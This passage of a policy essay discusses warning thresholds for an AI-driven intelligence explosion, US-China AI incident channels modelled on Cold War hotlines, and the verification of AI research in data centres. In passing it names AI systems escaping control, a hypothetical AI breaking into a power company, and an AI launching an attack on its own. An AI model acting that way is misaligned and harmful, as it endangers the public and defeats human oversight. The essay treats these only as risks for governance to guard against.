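A government that waited for the final stage would almost never act on a false alarm, but it would do nothing in about five of the 20 real explosions. Under the staged scheme, it would take minor precautions in 18 of them, but it would also have a false alert about every two and a half years, each taking up little more than some staff time. Real evidence is never fully independent, so the later stages would give more false alarms than these figures suggest.

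In April 2026 the jump in Mythos Preview's score could have triggered an alert, depending on the level agreed. The interviews in which staff credited human researchers, together with Opus 4.7's return to the old trend, would probably have kept the response from going further. But outside reviewers would have arrived in April instead of August, and they could have kept checking as new models came out. By November METR's findings came close to justifying the middle stage, though no experiment supported them, and nothing published by then would have justified the last stage.

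### Would there be time to confirm a warning?

The most serious objection is that an intelligence explosion might be over before the panel had finished. In Chan and colleagues' 17-month estimate, the pace rises slowly at first and then very quickly:

| Months after full automation | Speed of progress compared with the start |
|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.3 times |
| 8 | 1.7 times |
| 10.5 | 2.2 times |
| 14 | 3.9 times |
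| 16 | 6.6 times |
| 17 | About 11 times |

Six weeks of checking would therefore do little harm near the beginning, when the pace is barely changing. If checking began in month 14 and took two months, the pace would rise from about four times to nearly seven times in that period. A late alert does more harm than a slow confirmation, which is a reason to set the first threshold low and accept many false alerts.

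The explosion could also be faster. If the first doubling of software quality took half as long, perhaps because AI had already doubled the pace before full automation, the same acceleration would take between eight and nine months. The scheme's four and a half months would then use up about half of that time. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He is extrapolating from a short period, but a good scheme should still work if he is right.

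Companies can speed up reviews by preparing for them. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, whereas its quick check of Mythos 5.1 needed only ten business days of access to the model. The quick check was shallower, but reviewers who worked at the company permanently would already know the data and the staff when an alert came. Bodkin and colleagues also recommend embedded auditors. The company and the reviewers should agree beforehand on what they can publish, so they don't spend the first weeks of an intelligence explosion negotiating over deletions.

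The scheme also needs a rule for what happens if the investigation's deadline passes without an answer. If the alarm lapses, a company can end it by being slow to hand over data. If the alarm moves up a stage, confusion alone could cause escalation. The safest default is to keep the existing precautions in place, extend the investigation once, and publicly name anyone who has refused to cooperate.

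None of this would reassure a government that thought a rival's intelligence explosion would be unstoppable within weeks, and it might want to attack at the first alert. But the case for attacking so early also depends on the attack working and not leading to nuclear war, and a shorter investigation would not make either more likely.

### Companies that manage to the metric

Once a threshold has consequences, a company has a reason to influence the estimate. Without lying, it could delay scoring a strong model until after a reporting date, choose a more flattering baseline, or count some AI work as human. If the threshold is two and the estimate is 1.97, a small choice about method can decide whether the estimate reaches the threshold.

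Companies can also face pressure to report a high number, so outsiders can't assume that they will always prefer a low one. Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold while it was preparing to sell shares, and some investors might see rapid acceleration as a reason to buy. The filing does not show that the company exaggerated, since the law requires it to tell investors about serious risks.

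Companies can also change the threshold. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology is changing quickly, and Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But a rival government can't rely on a threshold that may change next month. Companies could wait 90 days before putting a change into effect, and report their results under both the old and new versions in the meantime.

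It helps if outsiders choose what to examine. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI. This is harder to fake than a score, but it measures how well people understand the work, not how fast AI is improving. A careless team could fail when AI progress isn't accelerating, and a small group of brilliant researchers might pass during an intelligence explosion. The audits would therefore be better as a check on human control than as an alarm.

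At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy make the final decision on risk reports. An independent panel would have less to gain from deciding either way. Anthropic already wants its outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company and not to depend on its goodwill. The same rules could apply to a panel with the power to declare that a stage has been reached. The panel would probably also need a legal right to the company's data, since the company could otherwise refuse to share it.

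### Public or secret thresholds?

If a threshold is public, a rival knows exactly how far it can go without crossing it. Suppose the threshold is twice the normal pace of progress. A rival company could stay at 1.9 times and make 3.8 years of progress in two years without triggering the warning, nearly as much as the four years it would make at twice the pace. The threshold may still be partly successful, because it is meant in part to make rivals hold back. But a single threshold works badly when the danger increases gradually. With several thresholds, each triggering a slightly stronger response, a rival gains less by stopping just below any one of them.

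Publishing every detail would also help a forger, who would know which figure to fake in order to cause an alarm.

Secret thresholds make accidental escalation more likely. The KGB kept its list of signs secret, so NATO's planners could not know that some of their routine activities were on it. They therefore could not avoid those activities or explain them in advance. An AI company could similarly cut off foreign access to its models for commercial reasons, without knowing that a foreign ministry had chosen this as a sign of an intelligence explosion.

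Governments could publish their definition of an intelligence explosion, the kinds of evidence they would require and the response at each stage, while keeping the raw data confidential, along with the choice of which tests to run and when. Tax authorities make a similar compromise that works: they publish the law and the penalties, but not how they select people for an audit. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests something similar for the most sensitive metrics, which companies would share only with auditors or key officials. The published part would have to match what the government intended to do. If its armed forces had a separate, secret threshold for sabotage, rivals who discovered it would have good reason to distrust the public one.

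## What could rival governments tell each other when a warning sounds?

If a government publishes its threshold, a rival knows beforehand what that government will treat as dangerous. Once a warning sounds, the rival will want to know what has happened and whether anyone is preparing to attack. The United States and the Soviet Union spent decades building ways to answer such questions about missiles. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work.

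### Hotlines and notices in the Cold War

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, one of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to arrive. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that a telegraph company's messenger collected his coded cables by bicycle. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. It connected teleprinters, not telephones, and each side wrote in its own language, so leaders had time to think and did not have to rely on an interpreter's hurried translation.

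The United States and the Soviet Union used their hotline during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, the US Navy sent aircraft towards it. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Soviet forces might have detected the aircraft, but they could not have learned the purpose of the flight that way.

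A hotline helps only if both governments use it. No known record shows Soviet leaders using theirs to ask about Able Archer in 1983. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents in September 1971. Each promised to tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each also promised to report if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or signs of interference, that could create such a risk. The second promise is the more useful precedent for AI, because it required a government to disclose an alarming reading from its own instruments before anyone knew whether it was correct. But the agreement, though already in force, did not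 prevent Brezhnev and the Carter administration from quarrelling over the false alarm of November 1979.

In 1987 the two governments agreed to create a separate channel for routine messages through nuclear risk reduction centres, one in each capital, which opened the following year. Two American senators, Sam Nunn and John Warner, had wanted the centres to help manage crises, but the governments settled for offices that exchange standard messages. Under an agreement of May 1988, each side gives at least 24 hours' notice before launching an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile will land, but not how the missile works.

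These routine exchanges have been durable. By early 2023 the United States and Russia had sent each other more than 25,000 messages under New START, a treaty limiting their long-range nuclear weapons. Russia then suspended its participation, but said it would keep giving launch notices under the 1988 agreement.

A plan to share warning data was less successful. Around New Year 2000, Russian and American officers watched for missile launches together in Colorado, in case the "millennium bug" in computers caused a false alarm. That June, Presidents Clinton and Putin agreed to open a permanent joint warning centre in Moscow, where each side could have compared its readings with the other's. It never opened, because the governments argued about taxes and legal liability, and then relations got worse.

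Nobody can show that any of these arrangements prevented a war. The launch notices probably did the most to prevent ordinary misunderstandings, because officers sent them routinely and did not have to improvise in a crisis. But the notices worked only if they reached the right people, and Norway's notice in 1995 did not.

### What an AI channel could carry

Each Cold War arrangement has a possible AI counterpart.

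| Cold War arrangement | What it carried | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Leaders' explanations in a crisis | A staffed line for questions about a suspected acceleration |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Reports of unexplained incidents and alarming sensor readings | Reports of AI systems escaping control and of warning thresholds crossed |
| Launch notices, 1988 | Date, launch area and landing area | Advance notice of large automated research runs |
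| Joint warning centre, agreed in 2000 | Data from both sides' sensors | Agreed indicators that both sides calculate in the same way |

Researchers had suggested some of this before AI did much AI research. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop organised by OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed crisis hotlines and incident sharing. It also proposed publishing documentation of AI models, marking content to show where it came from, holding joint tests and exercises, and sharing datasets and evaluations. The participants thought companies would have to take part because they build most of the leading models. None of the six measures covered how fast AI was improving itself.

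Chan and colleagues come closer to addressing that problem. They want countries to share incidents, develop norms for reporting early-warning indicators, and make clear whether and how they would deter a rival from expanding automated AI research. They don't specify what a report would contain or who would receive it.

Domestic reporting would have to come first, because a government can't tell a rival what its own companies have not told it. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which indicators to report. They also want to know how companies divide their research spending between people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for AI systems that do the research. A government with those figures could tell a rival whether an acceleration had followed a large purchase of chips.

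A notice of an automated research run could be as short as a missile launch notice, giving only the start date, approximate computing power, expected duration and an official to contact. Deciding what counts as a run is harder, because a company that already uses AI agents for research every day simply uses more of them, with no exact starting moment like that of a missile launch. Governments could instead require notice of a planned increase, for example if a company expected to double its research agents' computing power within a month.

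Advance notice would also lower the share of unexplained alarms that are false. In the earlier invented example with a 2% base rate, there were 116 alarms in 1,000 quarters, of which 18 were true. Suppose governments can use notices to explain 70% of the false alarms, perhaps because a company has announced a much larger model, but also wrongly dismiss 10% of the true ones. About 29 false alarms and 16 true ones remain, so an unexplained alarm has a 36% chance of being true, up from 15.5% for any alarm without notices.

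The rival would have far fewer scares but would have good reason to take each remaining one more seriously. If a company forgot to send a notice, the rival could therefore be more afraid than if the system had never existed. A government could also try to hide a real intelligence explosion by describing it as a routine expansion.

A channel for questions would help with events that nobody had announced. In April 2026, Chinese officials could have asked whether the jump in Mythos Preview's score came from a change in the tests or from AI doing the research. An American office could have replied with both of Anthropic's estimates of the speed-up and explained why they differed. A Chinese analyst who had seen only the higher estimate would have learned of the lower one, which would have been useful even if the analyst didn't trust the rest of the reply.

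### What the United States and China have agreed

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the US and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to start new talks on AI safety. They held the first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Xi Jinping visited Washington, and the governments agreed to talk again in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

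The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the countries to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The channel has a vocabulary problem. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents", but the White House text refers to "SI incidents", using the Trump administration's new term for AI, "super intelligence". An American message about an SI incident might concern an ordinary chatbot, but a Chinese reader who took the term literally would think that the United States had built a superintelligence and that something had gone wrong with it. The two governments could avoid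 this by agreeing on a short bilingual glossary.

It is also unclear whether the channel would cover an intelligence explosion. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes the proposal as a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. An AI system breaking into a power company would clearly qualify. But a company whose research had doubled in speed might not consider that an incident, even though a rival could find it more frightening than a break-in. Either side should therefore be able to use the channel to ask questions when nobody has reported an incident.

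EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that the governments had also not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Holding the talks alongside trade negotiations may have made them easier to start, but trade officials would not normally judge whether a rival was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Unless they can quickly reach intelligence analysts and military commanders, a reassuring message could fail to get to the people assessing the threat, as Norway's letter did.

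Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for more communication about AI's safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). At the same gathering, Trump opposed global AI rules, as reported in EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

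Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would rule out an AI system launching an attack by itself in response to a false warning. It would not stop a frightened president from ordering one, and a human would probably have made that decision even without the agreement.

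Relations remained competitive. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi planned to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December. As of early December, there was no public sign that the incident channel was working.

Russia has agreed only to general principles. In Shenzhen it signed a declaration with the United States and China that promised dialogue on nuclear risks but gave no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals.

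### Declarations by other governments

In late September, a group of heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Brakel (2026) responded in *We must pressure AI companies* on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI. He welcomed the leaders' call for an international governance institution and their recognition that companies could not manage the risks alone. He also wanted countries to spend more on hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China.

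Six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. The French government might therefore receive an alert about a leading American model while the Chinese government heard only rumours.

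Britain hopes to bring in more of the important countries when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The United States, China and Russia are all members. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses of AI, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Trump's opposition to global rules makes a binding compact unlikely, but countries might still agree on a voluntary format for incident reports.

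### What could inspectors learn inside a data centre?

Anyone with suitable radar can check a missile launch notice, but a government that receives a notice about automated AI research has no independent way to check it. It would have to trust the sender or rely on some form of inspection.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI work. One uses security features built into AI chips, and two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips. The other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower protections. Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify compliance, but that much of the technology still needs to be built and tested.

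To monitor a data centre, inspectors could first count its chips. A device on the network cables would then record a digital fingerprint of the data passing through, without revealing the data itself, and the company would declare what work the chips did. Inspectors would pick short periods at random and have a sealed computer, which both sides trust, repeat the work declared for those periods. If the new fingerprints matched the recorded ones closely enough, the computer would report a match and reveal nothing else.

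Inspectors can use random checks to catch cheating without examining everything. If a company misdescribes 1% of its work and inspectors check 300 random samples, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one misdescribed sample. This assumes that every check works and that the company can't predict which samples inspectors will choose. The checks also cover only the chips that inspectors know about, and satellites may overlook a smaller data centre.

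With such a system, a government could learn roughly how much computing power a company used for training models, serving customers and running research agents, but not whether the research was succeeding. A million AI researchers may use as much computing power when they are running out of good ideas as when they have started an intelligence explosion.

Inspectors would have to look at results to tell these apart. They could test successive unreleased models and repeat experiments on how much each one helped with research. This would require access to the company's staff and most valuable secrets, which foreign inspectors would be unlikely to get. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a University of Oxford report, considers how states could check compliance with various AI agreements, but an agreed limit on computing power is easier to check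 than a claim that research is not accelerating.

Domestic inspectors may be more practical for now. Brakel notes that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed on-site inspectors to test the safety of their systems. Chan and colleagues suggest placing independent auditors inside some AI companies, citing American nuclear and banking regulators as models. Such inspectors could collect evidence for their government to share with rivals in summary form.

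Even an imperfect inspection can be much more informative than a denial. Suppose a rival puts the chance of an explosion at 15.5% after an alarm, and inspectors would find nothing unusual in 90% of cases without an explosion and 20% of cases with one. A report that they found nothing unusual would cut the probability to about 4%, whereas a routine denial would not change it.

### Would disclosure help competitors or cause alarm?

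Companies have good reason to worry about what they disclose. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's report because it could speed up other developers, and companies would be even less willing to share such evidence with a foreign government. Former American officials told Chow that AI talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a good reason for Americans to attend, but it also gives the Chinese good reason to say as little as possible.

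Aggregated figures would reveal much less. METR could publish its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up without explaining how Anthropic achieved it. A competitor who learned from the estimate that a large acceleration is possible would still have more reason to look for it, but this disclosure seems minor when companies already announce new models and boast about their engineers' productivity.

A national average would protect each company's privacy, but it could also hide one company in the early stages of an explosion. METR's estimated speed-up across all developers, for example, was 1.4, well below Anthropic's 1.9. Governments could instead exchange the highest figure for any company in their country, with its range of uncertainty but without the company's name. Analysts could often guess the company, but they still wouldn't learn its methods.

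Disclosure could also cause the panic it is meant to prevent. A government that reports a crossed threshold gives a rival some real evidence of an intelligence explosion, and a rival that fears total domination might act on fairly weak evidence. Keeping quiet isn't necessarily safer, because employees talk to reporters and spies steal documents. A rival that first hears of an acceleration from an anonymous source will probably also wonder why the other government hid it. An official message can at least include the uncertainty and any innocent explanation.

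This reply is weaker if the explosion is real, because a government with a decisive lead would be tempted to hide it and its rival would discount any reassurance. Concealment would be harder if the governments sent each other figures on a fixed schedule, calculated by a method they had agreed on beforehand. A late or missing report would then be a reason to ask questions, whereas a government that reports only when it chooses can stay silent without attracting attention.

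Outside auditors could make the figures more believable, but Chinese officials might not trust an American auditor, or American officials a Chinese one. A joint team could include specialists from both countries and from a third. Auditors in each country would give the team a few agreed figures and answer its questions, so the foreign members would not need direct access to the companies' code. This would protect secrets better than open inspection, although each government would still have to trust the other's auditors not to invent the data.

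The two governments could test such an arrangement on past cases before relying on it in a crisis. They could give analysts in both countries the public data on the AI acceleration of 2024 and ask each group how large the acceleration was and what caused it. If the analysts disagreed, the governments would have time to find out why, since the event was already over.
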